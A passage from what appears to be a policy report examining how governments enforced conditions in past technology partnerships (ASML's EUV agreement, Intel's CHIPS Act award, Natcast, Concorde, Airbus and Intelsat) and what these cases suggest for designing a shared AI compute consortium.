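- It would buy 55% of the components for its future commercial EUV machines from American suppliers.
- It would share technology from EUCLIDES, the European EUV programme that it led.

VerWey takes these terms from reports in the trade newspaper EE Times, not from the contract. According to an extract from one report, which a reader posted in the online discussion *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools*, Under Secretary of Energy Ernest Moniz said that ASML had agreed to build the factory "if the EUV technology proves viable". The factory would then supply everything that ASML sold in the United States. ASML would also set up an American research centre.

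ASML did bring EUCLIDES closer to the American research. The promise about the factory took much longer to test, because the technology was years behind schedule. EUV LLC had hoped to have a machine ready for chip factories by 2004, but it closed that year, having built the first prototype and left several hard engineering problems unsolved. ASML shipped its first pre-production machine in 2010 and its first production machine in 2013, and chips made with EUV reached customers only in 2019. The 2010 machine went to Samsung, which had not belonged to EUV LLC, so members did not get the priority that had been planned for them.

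EUV had proved viable by any ordinary standard, but ASML never moved the assembly of its American orders to the United States. *ASML Launches Engineering Academy in Phoenix* describes the most advanced machines, which cost about $400 million each, leaving ASML's Dutch manufacturing site on several cargo planes. ASML does manufacture in America, at a large plant in Wilton, Connecticut, where it announced a $200 million expansion during the Biden administration (Commerce Department, *Deputy Secretary Don Graves joins Dutch Semiconductor Equipment Company ASML*). This substantially benefits the American economy and might well have satisfied the loose "net U.S. benefit" clause, but it is much less than a factory that built complete EUV machines for every American customer.

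ASML probably missed the 55% target as well. American export law can apply to a foreign machine sold to China if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. Reuters reported in 2020 that a Commerce Department audit had found ASML's EUV machine to be below this threshold. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the export rule leaves out American parts that need no licence, but the difference is large. American officials who wanted to stop ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China therefore could not forbid it themselves and had to persuade the Dutch government to withhold an export licence.

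### Why nobody enforced them

The government had the most leverage in 1999, when it could still refuse to let ASML join. Once ASML's engineers had learned from the laboratories, officials could not take that knowledge back. EUV LLC, which held the contract with ASML, closed before ASML had a commercial machine. Its members also had little reason to complain about where a factory was built, since they mainly wanted working machines delivered on time.

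March-in rights would have been a poor substitute because they covered only inventions made under the laboratory agreement, and ASML and its suppliers had spent years solving later problems themselves. Even if the department had forced a licence for the original inventions, it would have needed another company that could use them.

ASML had bought one of the few candidates, SVG, which VerWey counts as the last American supplier of lithography machines. ASML made its offer in 2000, and the purchase needed approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers for national security risks. Officials were worried about the lens-polishing expertise of Tinsley Laboratories, which SVG owned. ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001) sets out the compromise. ASML would spend six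 months exploring its options for Tinsley, including a good-faith effort to sell it. If no sale followed, ASML would have to run Tinsley under CFIUS restrictions.

The condition on Tinsley was much better designed than the promise about the factory. It had a deadline, applied to a named business, and included a fallback if ASML could not find a buyer. The government obtained agreement before it gave its approval, as DARPA had done with SEMATECH's first grant. A compute consortium could likewise decide in advance what happens if a member fails to meet a demand.

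Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis (2000), in *National Technology Policy in Global Markets*, judged that the EUV agreement was better designed and managed than earlier ones of its kind, but that it also showed how hard it is to combine political and economic goals. The agreement eventually succeeded as a way to develop technology. The chipmakers got their machines, and the government got a technology that might otherwise have been abandoned. The condition about American factories did worst because only the government cared much about it, and the government had nothing left to withhold by the time the condition mattered.

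### Intel's CHIPS Act award

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 used subsidies to bring chip factories to the United States, and the Commerce Department tried not to pay companies for work they had only promised. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) with the department, signed on 25 November, offered up to $7.865 billion. Of this, $3.94 billion was for projects in Arizona, $1.86 billion for Oregon, $1.5 billion for Ohio and $500 million for New Mexico. The other $65 million was for training workers.

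Intel received nothing on signing. The department divided each project into milestones, and Intel could request a payment only after it had completed one and before a final deadline for that milestone. It also had to send invoices to prove that it had already spent at least as much on eligible costs as it was asking for. The department then checked a long list of other conditions:

- Intel had the permits it needed and had met the rules on construction workers' wages.
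- Its earlier statements to the department were still true in all important respects.
- It was not in default, and nothing had happened that seriously threatened the project.
- The Commerce Secretary had not suspended payments under the "guardrails", a set of limits on Intel's dealings with countries and companies that the government considered a security concern.

If everything was in order, the department approved the request and paid within 30 days. This arrangement meant the department did not have to sue to recover money that Intel had already spent.

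To check Intel's compliance, the department, its inspector general and Congress's auditors could visit the factories and examine project records. They could not demand manufacturing recipes or trade secrets unrelated to the project, and any outside consultants had to sign a confidentiality agreement first. A compute consortium would similarly need to check compliance while protecting a developer's training methods, and this arrangement is one workable compromise. The agreement's main terms on computer security would be less useful as a model. They called for "commercially reasonable" protection that followed prudent industry practice, so the industry largely set its own standard. If no AI company could yet keep out a hostile state's spies, a rule of this kind would not require any of them to do so.

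### Profit sharing and clawback

Intel also agreed to share unexpectedly high returns from the Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico projects. The calculation used each project's cumulative free cash flow, which is roughly the cash it had earned after operating and investment costs but before payments on debt. Once this passed a threshold *T*, Intel would owe:

payment = *p* × (cumulative cash flow − *T*) − earlier payments

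The percentage *p* is redacted in the published agreement. If it were 10% and a project had earned $2 billion more than the threshold, Intel would owe $200 million in total. Its payments for a project could not exceed 75% of the grant money it had received and kept for that project. In Ohio, where the maximum grant was $1.5 billion, the government could therefore recover at most $1.125 billion through profit sharing.

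The department could claw back grant money if Intel finished a project too late, used a factory for an unauthorised purpose, or sold grant-funded equipment without reinvesting the proceeds. It could also do so if Intel expanded chip production in a country of concern, or carried out prohibited research or licensing with a foreign entity of concern. The penalty for delay rose gradually and could eventually reach everything the department had paid for the project, but no more than 20% of that if the department expected Intel to finish within a year of the clawback date. In deciding how much to recover, the department could consider the reasons for the delay, including a downturn in the chip market.

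This flexibility makes the threat of penalties more credible, because a department that can only demand all of its money back will often do nothing rather than risk ruining a project that is merely late. For other breaches, the department could withhold payments, add conditions, reject future applications or, for some duties, ask a court to order Intel to comply. Those duties included reports, inspections and the guardrails, but not building the factories on schedule.

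Separate rules covered a possible breakup of Intel, which investors were discussing at the time. Until the projects were complete, or June 2031 at the latest, a change in control of Intel or of its manufacturing business could allow the department to demand its grants back. Some changes were acceptable if the companies kept building the factories and spent at least $5 billion a year on American chip research. If Intel gave up control of the manufacturing business, it also had to keep buying at least 60% of its most advanced chips from that business.

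Intel could also usually settle a serious default that it had not caused on purpose by repaying the grants, or in some cases only those for the affected project, and cancelling the rest of the award. Repayment is a reasonable remedy for a factory subsidy, since it puts the government roughly back where it started. But an AI developer that broke a safety condition and refunded the price of its compute would still have the model, so a compute consortium whose only remedy was repayment would in effect let developers buy permission to break its rules.

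### The government becomes a shareholder

Intel could not easily escape the agreement without the government's help, but the department could waive the conditions for payment, and most of Intel's continuing duties, with only a written statement. In August 2025, nine months after the signing, a new administration went much further and renegotiated the deal.

Intel had by then received $2.2 billion of the award. The Trump administration agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion and another $3.2 billion that Intel was due under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. In return for this $8.9 billion, the government would get 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about 9.9% of the company. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that taxpayers should own something in return for the grants.

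Intel no longer had to meet the construction milestones to get its money, and it received the $5.7 billion sooner than the original schedule allowed. Intel announced that the profit-sharing and clawback terms on the first $2.2 billion would also be dropped, to give the company permanent capital. The amended agreement still barred Intel from spending the money on dividends or share buybacks, and limited expansion in certain countries and some changes of control. The government also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, exercisable only if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business fell below 51%. A sale of that business would therefore dilute the other shareholders.

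This may have been a good financial bargain for the public. The shares can rise in value without limit, whereas the profit-sharing payments were capped, and Intel badly needed cash. The deal was much weaker as a way to make Intel build particular factories by particular dates. The government accepted no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also now benefits when Intel's share price rises, which could make a later administration more reluctant to punish the company. A government that owned part of an AI developer would have the same conflict of interest when a failed safety test threatened to delay a profitable model.

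The administration has used this approach elsewhere, including for EUV. In December 2025 the Commerce Department planned to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup developing a new light source for EUV machines, and to take a stake in the company. *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source* (van Gerven, 2025) lists Intel among the earlier investments.

### Natcast loses the national centre

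The CHIPS Act also called for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private consortium for research and prototypes. The Commerce Department did not want to run it directly. In 2023 an outside committee appointed by the department chose the first trustees of Natcast, a new nonprofit that would run the consortium and admit its members.

The national EUV centre came closest of all the American chip programmes to a shared compute facility. EUV machines are too expensive for most researchers and small companies, so the centre planned to give its members access to them at a site in Albany, New York. Van Gerven (2024) reported in *US sets up national EUV center in New York* that the government committed $825 million to the site in October 2024. Members were to have standard EUV machines in 2025 and more precise high-NA machines in 2026, according to eeNews Europe's *US funds 1bn centre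 to take on ASML in EUV lithography*. The operator of such scarce equipment could attach conditions to its use, much as a compute consortium could.

Natcast did not last long enough to show how well that would work. In August 2025 Lutnick told it that its agreement with the department, worth up to $7.4 billion, was invalid, and moved to take back the money and the programme. He called Natcast a "slush fund" for allies of the previous administration. He argued that a federal agency may not create a corporation to do the government's work unless a law specifically authorises it. Congress had told the department to establish the centre, but had not told it to create Natcast. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency within the Commerce Department, was to take over.

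The nonprofit structure was meant to give the centre some distance from politics, but it may have made the centre easier to dismantle. Natcast had almost no income apart from the federal award and no explicit basis in statute, so its survival depended on the department that had created it. Its members could have lost access even if they had followed every rule. If companies expect a public facility to disappear after an election, they will keep an alternative supplier, and the threat of exclusion will matter less to them.

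### Who can release a company from its duties

Under its 2024 agreement, Intel had to finish a milestone before it could collect its next payment. Intel could not escape this condition on its own, but the Commerce Department could change the agreement with Intel's consent, and Intel had good reason to accept easier terms. Staged payments therefore help a government hold a company to its commitments, but they do little to stop a later government that wants different terms.

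Putting a condition in a statute makes it harder to remove. The CHIPS Act requires limits on expansion in countries such as China, and those limits survived the 2025 Intel deal. The Act also lets the Commerce Secretary excuse a company from clawback for delay, but only after formally finding that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause, and after notifying Congress. In the Intel deal, the administration replaced the terms of the grant with a purchase of shares, and did not present this as excusing a delay. A legislature that wants a condition to last would therefore have to restrict amendments and new forms of payment as well as waivers.

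Statutes have limits too, since officials can decline to enforce them and Congress can repeal them. A consortium could add protection by requiring a second party, such as an independent safety institute or another government that had paid for part of the facility, to approve any waiver. It could also publish each waiver and the reasons for it, so that members would know if a competitor had received easier terms. The second party would need to be able to approve sensible updates quickly, such as a new compute threshold, and still refuse a favour to a company that had fallen behind.

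## Airbus and Concorde: sharing work and leaving a joint programme

In November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde, which neither could safely leave without the other's consent. In 1969 Britain withdrew from a second joint airliner, Airbus, before making a binding commitment, and it rejoined ten years later. Many of the same ministries and companies worked on both aircraft, so the main difference was how firmly each agreement bound its members.

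### Concorde's treaty

The treaty, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), has only seven short articles. Britain and France would share the work, the governments' spending and the proceeds of sales equally, measuring each country's work by what it cost. The split had to be equal for the aircraft as a whole but could be uneven for individual parts. Britain was to do two thirds of the engine's development and 40% of the airframe's, according to a debate in Hansard (1962), the official record of Parliament. A standing committee of officials supervised progress, but it could only report to the governments and propose measures.

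The Concorde treaty had no exit clause. A minister confirmed this in Parliament (Hansard, 1973) and added that the treaty did not define how large a change would count as a new design. It also made no provision for one country to carry on alone. Sakade explains in *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* that the governments chose a treaty, and registered it with the United Nations, partly to protect the project from American pressure.

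Britain's new Labour government tried to withdraw from Concorde in 1964. It had inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and wanted to cancel expensive prestige projects. Johnman and Lynch (2002), in *A treaty too far?*, describe how ministers then discovered that an international treaty, rather than a commercial contract, bound Britain to the project. France might claim heavy damages, and officials thought cancelling would probably cost more than continuing.

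The same fear kept Britain in the project for another ten years. In July 1970 the attorney-general estimated possible damages at £40 million to £230 million. That September the cabinet secretary advised that Britain would lose any further money it spent, even on the most favourable assumptions. Edward Heath's government carried on because it was negotiating to join the European Economic Community and did not want a quarrel with France. In January 1973 Pan Am gave up its options to buy Concorde, and other airlines soon did the same.

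By 1974 the partners had built or started 16 aircraft, and five of them had no likely buyer. British Airways expected to lose £110 million over ten years by flying its own Concordes. France wanted to build three more. Harold Wilson, who had returned as Prime Minister after Heath, asked the French Prime Minister, Jacques Chirac, whether France would agree to abandon the project, and Chirac said no. At the end of the year the two governments agreed to finish the 16 and build no more.

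Concorde entered service in 1976, three years late. It had cost over £1.3 billion, against an original estimate of £70 million, according to History of Government's *Concorde's first British test flight* (2019). Inflation and technical problems account for part of the increase, so the missing exit clause cannot explain all of it. But the treaty kept Britain paying for years after its ministers had stopped expecting a return. Sakade concludes that staying cost Britain more than paying off France would have, though no court ever ruled on what Britain would have owed. Officials in 1964 had judged the opposite, but they were probably comparing the damages with cost forecasts that turned out to be far too low.

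Under this arrangement, France could prevent Britain from stopping the project but could not enlarge it without Britain's consent. Similarly, if a compute consortium needed every member's consent to halt a training run, the member keenest to continue could prevent the halt.

### How Britain left Airbus

Britain proposed the Airbus to France in February 1965, and West Germany joined the talks the next year. After Concorde, British ministers wanted evidence that the Airbus would pay for itself. The three governments signed a memorandum of understanding in September 1967, but it covered only a design stage, and they had until the end of July 1968 to commit fully. Lynch and Johnman's *Technological Non-Co-operation* uses British and French archives to trace what happened between those two dates.

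The memorandum was based on a trade in which Rolls-Royce would provide the engines and the French company Sud Aviation would lead work on the airframe. According to the Avro Heritage Museum, France would build the cockpit, the control systems and parts of the fuselage, Germany would build most of the fuselage, and the British company Hawker Siddeley would make the wings.

Rolls-Royce also hoped to sell a different engine to Lockheed, an American company that was planning its own wide-body airliner. Sud Aviation sent a delegation to the Rolls-Royce factory in Derby to check that it could manage both engines. The delegation came back worried that the Lockheed engine was getting most of the attention. In March 1968 Rolls-Royce won the Lockheed order, helped by a shadow company that it had set up with City financiers to order Lockheed's aircraft. Two months later Boeing announced a direct competitor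 to Airbus.

In December 1968 Sud Aviation presented a smaller Airbus, which might use American engines. British officials argued that this change took the project outside the memorandum. Another British manufacturer was seeking government money for a rival airliner. On 25 March 1969 the cabinet decided not to take part. The engine order had been France and Germany's main means of keeping Britain in the project, and once they refused to guarantee it, Britain had much less reason to stay.

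Hawker Siddeley had already done most of the wing's design, and nobody was sure that another company could take over. The German minister Franz-Josef Strauss therefore arranged for West Germany to pay 60% of the wing's development costs, and Hawker Siddeley signed a fixed-price contract to supply the wings. It kept the work but had no say in how the partners ran the programme. Rolls-Royce did worse, because the partners chose a General Electric engine. A government could thus leave the programme without its companies leaving too, and the partners could keep a company in by paying it.

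### The partnership and Britain's return

France and Germany signed their own agreement on 29 May 1969. According to IRSEM (2025), the French military academy's research institute, Airbus Industrie became a *groupement d'intérêt économique* on 18 December 1970. This kind of commercial partnership did not have to publish accounts or pay tax. The members pooled capital and gave up the right to build competing aircraft.

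By 1978 Hawker Siddeley had become part of state-owned British Aerospace, whose two main options were to become a subcontractor to Boeing and share the financial risk, or to join Airbus as a full member. A minister explained in Hansard (1979) that Boeing's offer would have used only some of the company's skills and would not have preserved its ability to design aircraft.

The terms of Britain's return, in Hansard (1978), gave British Aerospace a 20% share of Airbus Industrie from 1 January 1979 and a substantial part of the work on the new A310 and later aircraft. They also raised the majority needed for major decisions from 75% to more than 80%. The other members held exactly 80% between them, so they could not make these decisions without British Aerospace.

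The French and Germans insisted on one exception to Britain's new veto, because the British state also owned Rolls-Royce and might have used the veto to protect sales of British engines. The 75% rule still applied to decisions about developing the existing A300 where it competed with aircraft that had British engines. The exception would end after the 150th delivery or in August 1981, whichever came first, or immediately if British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy from Airbus. A compute consortium could use a similar rule to stop a member from vetoing action over its own model, without affecting its other votes.

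Money, votes and work were closely connected. Governments lent money to develop each aircraft, and their countries received work in proportion to the loans, according to Travel Agent Central's *UK Government Pledges Launch Aid Package to Airbus*. Britain typically received about a fifth of the work, matching its 20% share. Membership also helped smaller British suppliers. A minister said that French and German equipment makers had been given preference, but that British ones could compete equally under the new terms (Hansard, 1978).

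All the members promised not to join a competing project unless the others agreed, so the condition covered their work outside the partnership as well as inside it. An equivalent for AI would also apply to training runs on a commercial cloud. A consortium would find compliance much harder to check there than with aircraft, since nobody could launch a competing airliner in secret.

### Repayable launch aid

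With launch aid, a government advances money to design an aircraft and is repaid through a levy on each one sold. The government can earn more than it lent if the aircraft sells well, but may never recover its money if sales are poor.

Britain's aid for the A320, a smaller airliner that became very successful, is a useful example. British Aerospace agreed to repay £50 million on fixed dates between 1990 and 1992 and another £200 million through levies, according to Hansard (1986). The government paid out the money between 1984 and 1988. By February 1997 its position, as a minister gave it in Hansard (1997), was:

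£250.2 million repaid − £249.3 million advanced = £0.9 million

That is very little for such a long wait. The yearly payments in a second parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1997) imply that the company had each pound for about seven years on average, while inflation reduced its value. But the levies continued, and Aviation Strategy puts their total at £334.6 million by 1998/99, £85.3 million more than the government had advanced.

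Other aircraft were less successful. In March 2000, Britain promised £530 million for the A380, a very large airliner. When sales were weak in 2018, Airbus negotiated easier terms with its government lenders (AJOT, *Airbus super jumbo sheds financial weight in new state aid deal*). Its chief executive called the levies "quite a burden". The governments had little choice, because they would collect no levies if Airbus stopped building the aircraft. Even so, Britain came out ahead in cash terms while the older aircraft were selling, receiving £777.5 million from Airbus in the seven years to 2004 and paying out £530 million (summed from figures in Hansard, 2004).

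### The American complaint

The United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in October 2004 that the loans were illegal subsidies. The WTO panel's main finding, quoted in Leeham News' *What the WTO held* (2010), was that all the challenged launch aid contracts were unsecured loans at below-market interest rates, with late repayment that depended on sales. Lester (2011), in *The WTO EC*, explains that the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed in 2011 that European subsidies, including launch aid, had cost Boeing sales, but did not rule out launch aid as such. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) put the aid at about $15 billion over 40 years in *WTO Appellate Body confirms landmark decision*.

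Airbus replied that it had to repay the money with interest, as the United States had accepted in a 1992 agreement. That agreement capped launch aid at 33% of a project's cost, according to Aviation Strategy's *Airbus prepares to bet the company*. Airbus' *WTO Backgrounder* (2019) also stressed that the panel had found a subsidy only to the extent that the interest rates were too low.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that the loans were gifts, but it does not refute the WTO's finding. A bank would have charged several years' interest on a loan for the A320, plus a premium for the risk that the aircraft would fail. A company that pays less than a bank would charge has received a subsidy, even if it repays the full amount it borrowed.

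The rulings had little effect on the contracts for years. In October 2019 the WTO authorised American countermeasures of up to about $7.5 billion a year, according to the Third World Network, and the United States put tariffs on Airbus aircraft. That December Airbus (2019) acknowledged that a new panel had found its changes to the loans for another airliner, the A350, insufficient. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus agreed further changes with France and Spain in 2020. Airbus thus conceded more once its customers faced tariffs, but almost 16 years after the complaint. In June 2021 Britain and the United States suspended their tariffs in the dispute for five years.

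### From partnership to company

Airbus had defenders in every member country because each was guaranteed work. In 1968 British ministers hoped that political unrest in France would end the project, but better-informed observers pointed out that two big French unions supported it. Strauss had an aerospace industry to protect in his Bavarian constituency. British ministers later said that membership would help safeguard several thousand jobs.

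The drawback was that each member was both an owner of Airbus and a supplier to it, with its own factories. Suppose British Aerospace charged £10 million more than necessary for a batch of wings. Airbus Industrie would lose £10 million, but British Aerospace would bear only a fifth of this loss through its share:

£10 million − (20% × £10 million) = £8 million gain

Every member had a similar temptation, and outsiders found the total cost hard to estimate because the partnership did not publish accounts. Fixed national shares could also leave work in the wrong place. The Conservative politician Norman Tebbit told Parliament in 1979 that Germany was subcontracting some of its Airbus work to other countries to reduce its losses.

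In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners moved their Airbus factories and design teams into a new company, EADS, in exchange for shares. The next year EADS and BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, put all their Airbus operations under a single company. The owners now earned money from the profits of the whole business, so they had much less to gain by overcharging it. This was probably a major reason for the change, along with the need to finance the A380 and compete with Boeing. (The F-35 fighter programme tried another remedy and made companies compete for work.)

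BAE sold its 20% stake in Airbus to EADS in 2006. This was the easiest of Britain's exits, because BAE was paid for its share and EADS took it over. Britain kept making the wings even though it no longer had an ownership stake, and its government later offered Airbus a $579 million loan for the A350, roughly half of what the company wanted.

### What the lenders could ask for

The governments depended heavily on the companies for information. In 1979 a leaked Treasury memorandum predicted that British Aerospace might lose £110 million on the A310, although a minister had said that the standard for the company's projects was a 20% return on assets. Tebbit pointed out that both departments must have used figures from the same source, the company and its sponsoring ministry. The minister answered that the government had made its own assessment and decided to accept British Aerospace's commercial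 judgment. This is a mild form of capture, in which a lender relies on the borrower's judgment of whether a loan is wise.

According to UKGI's *Repayable Launch Investment*, the British government's negotiators now bargain over the target return, the levy rate, the definition of the product, security for the loan and the length of the contract. A lender could therefore specify which aircraft its money was for, demand better protection against default, and offer less than the company wanted. The contracts are confidential, as a minister said in Hansard (2000), so they may contain other conditions.

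The lender's power had limits. It could not collect a levy on aircraft that Airbus did not sell. WTO rules prohibited it from making the aid conditional on exports or on the use of domestic parts. A national company with a blocking vote could stop a decision but could not force its partners to adopt one.

Governments relied on certification, not launch aid, to make airliners safe. Aviation authorities certified each aircraft, whoever had paid for it, and an uncertified airliner could not carry passengers. Concorde was also subject to American noise rules. In 1974 British ministers doubted that it would be able to land in New York, Tokyo or Sydney, and considered using this to persuade France to cancel. Britain and France owned the programme and could change their treaty by agreement, but they could not waive another country's landing conditions.

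## Intelsat: a shared satellite system and its rivals

Airbus's members promised not to join a competing project unless their partners agreed. Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, had a weaker rule that only required members to consult the others before setting up a competing system. Even so, it had a near-monopoly of international satellite service for more than a decade. Its position became much less secure in 1985, when the United States, its largest member, began to approve private competitors.

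### An American network with foreign partners

In 1961 the Soviet Union was ahead in human spaceflight, but the United States led in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes copying Intelsat for AI, explains that US officials wanted other countries to take part because they hoped a network that reached poor countries would win influence there. They expected AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, to serve only rich countries if it built a system alone. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors, to build the network with foreign partners.

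Fourteen states signed interim agreements in August 1964. Votes were based on each country's expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic, and the United States received 60.1%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. But if a dispute over budgets, contracts, launches or satellites lasted 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, and the Americans could go ahead with the support of those three countries alone. The American share could not fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined later.

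Comsat invested in the system for the United States and also managed all of it. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but they lacked the technology. In return for accepting American control, they got satellite service, free access to the inventions and a promise of new negotiations in 1969, by which time everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

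### The permanent treaty

The new negotiations took more than two years, and the permanent treaty came into force in February 1973. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, divided members into parties, which were states, and signatories, which put in the money. Each signatory was either a state or a telecommunications operator that a state had chosen, such as Comsat for the United States. If an operator withdrew, its government had to take over its place, choose another operator or leave Intelsat.

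| Body | Who sat on it | Votes | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | States | One each | General policy, treaty changes, findings on rival systems |
| Meeting of Signatories | Investors | One each | General rules on charges, capacity and ground equipment |
| Board of Governors | About 20 governors for the larger investors and groups of smaller ones | In proportion to use, up to 40% | Satellites, contracts and budgets |
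| Executive | Director General and staff | None | Daily management |

An operator that accounted for 5% of members' use had to provide 5% of the capital, on which it earned a return. Under operating rules reproduced by the Macau Government Printing Bureau, Intelsat reset the shares every 1 March based on charges over the previous six months. A member that moved its traffic elsewhere therefore lost influence. A compute consortium could use the same rule to reduce the votes of a developer that had moved to a commercial cloud. But the developer with the largest training runs would then have the most votes on what those runs were allowed to do.

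The 40% limit applied to each governor. Suppose the United States accounted for half the relevant use and the Board had 20 governors. The American governor would cast 40% of the vote, and the other 19 would share the remaining 10 points equally, which gave each about half a point. Major decisions could pass in either of two ways:

- At least four governors with two thirds of the weighted vote agreed.
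- All but three governors agreed, whatever their weight.

The United States' share of the vote fell from 60.1% in 1964, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, to a maximum of 40% in 1973. With 40%, it could stop the other members from reaching two thirds. But 17 of the 20 governors could overrule it by voting together, so it needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

Comsat lost the management of Intelsat more slowly. It kept a contract for technical and operational work until 1979, while a new Secretary General took over finance and administration. The Secretary General could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company. The treaty required a Director General to take charge by the end of 1976. Until then, Comsat reported directly to a Board on which it was the largest investor, an obvious conflict of interest.

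### Conditions on equipment and use

A country's earth station, the ground antenna that exchanges signals with a satellite, needed approval before it could use Intelsat's network. A compute consortium would need a similar condition on access. Intelsat's Board set the standards for approval and the procedures for monitoring each station's performance. Members had good reason to support this, because a badly adjusted station could disrupt other members' signals.

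Intelsat had less control over why people used the network. The treaty excluded military uses of specialised services such as navigation and earth observation, but not of ordinary telephone circuits. By the mid-1980s the Defense Department was the largest single American user (Schwartz 1986, *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit*). This did not break the treaty. However, a satellite operator can measure a signal's power and frequency far more easily than it can establish the purpose of a call, and a data centre operator has similar difficulty establishing the purpose of a training run.

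### The duty to consult

In the negotiations for the permanent treaty, the United States asked members to promise not to create or use any other system for international public communications. A group led by France wanted to allow regional systems. The French worried that too many contracts were going to American companies and that a monopoly would limit their own control over communications.

The compromise, Article XIV(d), required a member planning a separate international system to consult the Assembly, through the Board, "to avoid significant economic harm to the global system of INTELSAT". The Assembly also checked for radio interference and for any threat to direct links between members through Intelsat's satellites. It had six months to give its findings "in the form of recommendations". Domestic and specialised systems needed only a technical review, and the treaty exempted satellites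 used only for national security.

The Assembly's finding was not legally binding. Intelsat, the American government and the companies that hoped to compete all agreed on this, according to Schwartz. Intelsat maintained that a member had to consider the finding in good faith and explain any decision to ignore it. A member that refused to consult at all would have broken the treaty and could have faced arbitration or expulsion. Schwartz thought Intelsat was unlikely to expel the United States, because doing so would disrupt communications worldwide and badly damage Intelsat itself.

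The negotiators chose "significant" as a compromise between "any" and "substantial", and nobody had defined it. The Assembly approved every system it examined up to the mid-1980s. Arabsat could go ahead partly because its traffic would otherwise have used cables and other ground links. Indonesia's Palapa satellites linked remote parts of South-East Asia that Intelsat could not serve economically. Algeria even got permission to use Intersputnik, the Soviet system. These cases show that members were willing to consult when they expected approval, but none had to decide whether to obey a refusal.

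### Control of the rockets

The United States had a stronger way to discourage rivals, since other Western countries depended on it to launch large satellites. In a memorandum from before the negotiations, now in the National Archives, US officials described launches as "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments" to Intelsat. They opposed promising a launch even for a domestic Canadian satellite, because they feared that France would immediately ask for the same help with its Symphonie satellite.

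In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, written in January 1971, U. Alexis Johnson proposed to Comsat's president that the United States promise Europe a launch only for a regional system that two thirds of the Assembly had approved. He saw only "the remotest possibility" of such a majority if the United States objected. The Assembly's recommendation had no legal force, but under this rule it could decide whether a satellite reached orbit. Johnson acknowledged in his covering note that he had used language from Comsat with slight revisions, so Comsat had helped write the policy on new satellite systems even though it had the most to lose from them.

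This leverage worked only while other countries needed American rockets. Johnson hoped the offer of launches would persuade Europe to stop developing its own rockets, but Europe continued, and its Ariane rocket first flew in 1979. The rule also did not restrain American companies if their own government wanted to help them. A state that controlled the supply of advanced chips could similarly discourage its partners from building a rival to a compute consortium, but it could still supply its own developers.

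### The United States approves competitors

Intelsat's prices gave its heaviest users a reason to look elsewhere. It charged every customer the same rate for the same type of service, which kept prices down in countries with little traffic. Suppose it has 900 circuits on busy routes that cost $2,000 each to provide, and 100 on quiet routes that cost $12,000 each:

average cost = (900 × $2,000 + 100 × $12,000) ÷ 1,000 = $3,000

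A competitor that serves only the busy routes can charge $2,500 and still make a profit. If it takes half that traffic, Intelsat's average cost rises to about $3,800, and the remaining customers on busy routes have more reason to leave. A compute consortium would have the same problem if its largest developers subsidised universities or safety testing and a commercial cloud did not.

Between March 1983 and May 1984, five American companies applied to offer international satellite services. In November 1984 President Reagan decided that separate systems were in the national interest. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, approved them with conditions in July 1985. Extracts from its order, published by the Japanese space agency JAXA, explain how the FCC tried to protect Intelsat.

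The new systems could carry television and companies' private networks, but could not connect to the public telephone and telex networks, from which Intelsat earned most of its money. The FCC could withdraw a carrier's permission to use a separate system if the carrier broke this rule. It also required operators and foreign authorities to commit, in their agreements, to enforcing the rule. Three companies received conditional approval at once, while the other two had 30 days to correct their applications, according to another extract on JAXA's site. Each company needed at least one foreign authority to approve its service and join the consultation with Intelsat.

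The FCC also had to decide what counted as significant economic harm. It compared Intelsat's expected long-run return on capital with two other rates, the return on a risk-free investment and Intelsat's opportunity cost, meaning what investors could earn on a comparable investment elsewhere:

- return at or above the opportunity cost: no harm
- return between the risk-free rate and the opportunity cost: harm, but not significant harm
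- return below the risk-free rate: significant harm

Under this test, if the risk-free rate were 8% and the opportunity cost 12%, competitors could reduce Intelsat's return from 14% to 9% without causing significant harm. The test was economically reasonable, but a regulator in the country that wanted the new systems had chosen it. According to the FCC's conclusions on JAXA's site, the FCC would not license a system to operate until the consultation was over and the State Department had confirmed that the United States had met its obligations, but it did not require a favourable finding from Intelsat.

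Intelsat's Director General, Richard Colino, tried to make the clause stricter. He argued that members' general duty to support the treaty might forbid actions that would defeat its purpose. He also proposed a new test for separate systems, based on whether Intelsat could provide the planned service itself, how much traffic it would lose and whether that loss should be limited. The Board considered his proposal in June 1985 but did not adopt it. The United States preferred to keep judging each case separately and opposed fixed numerical limits. Colino had no vote on the Board and could not stop a member from going ahead.

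### From treaty organisation to company

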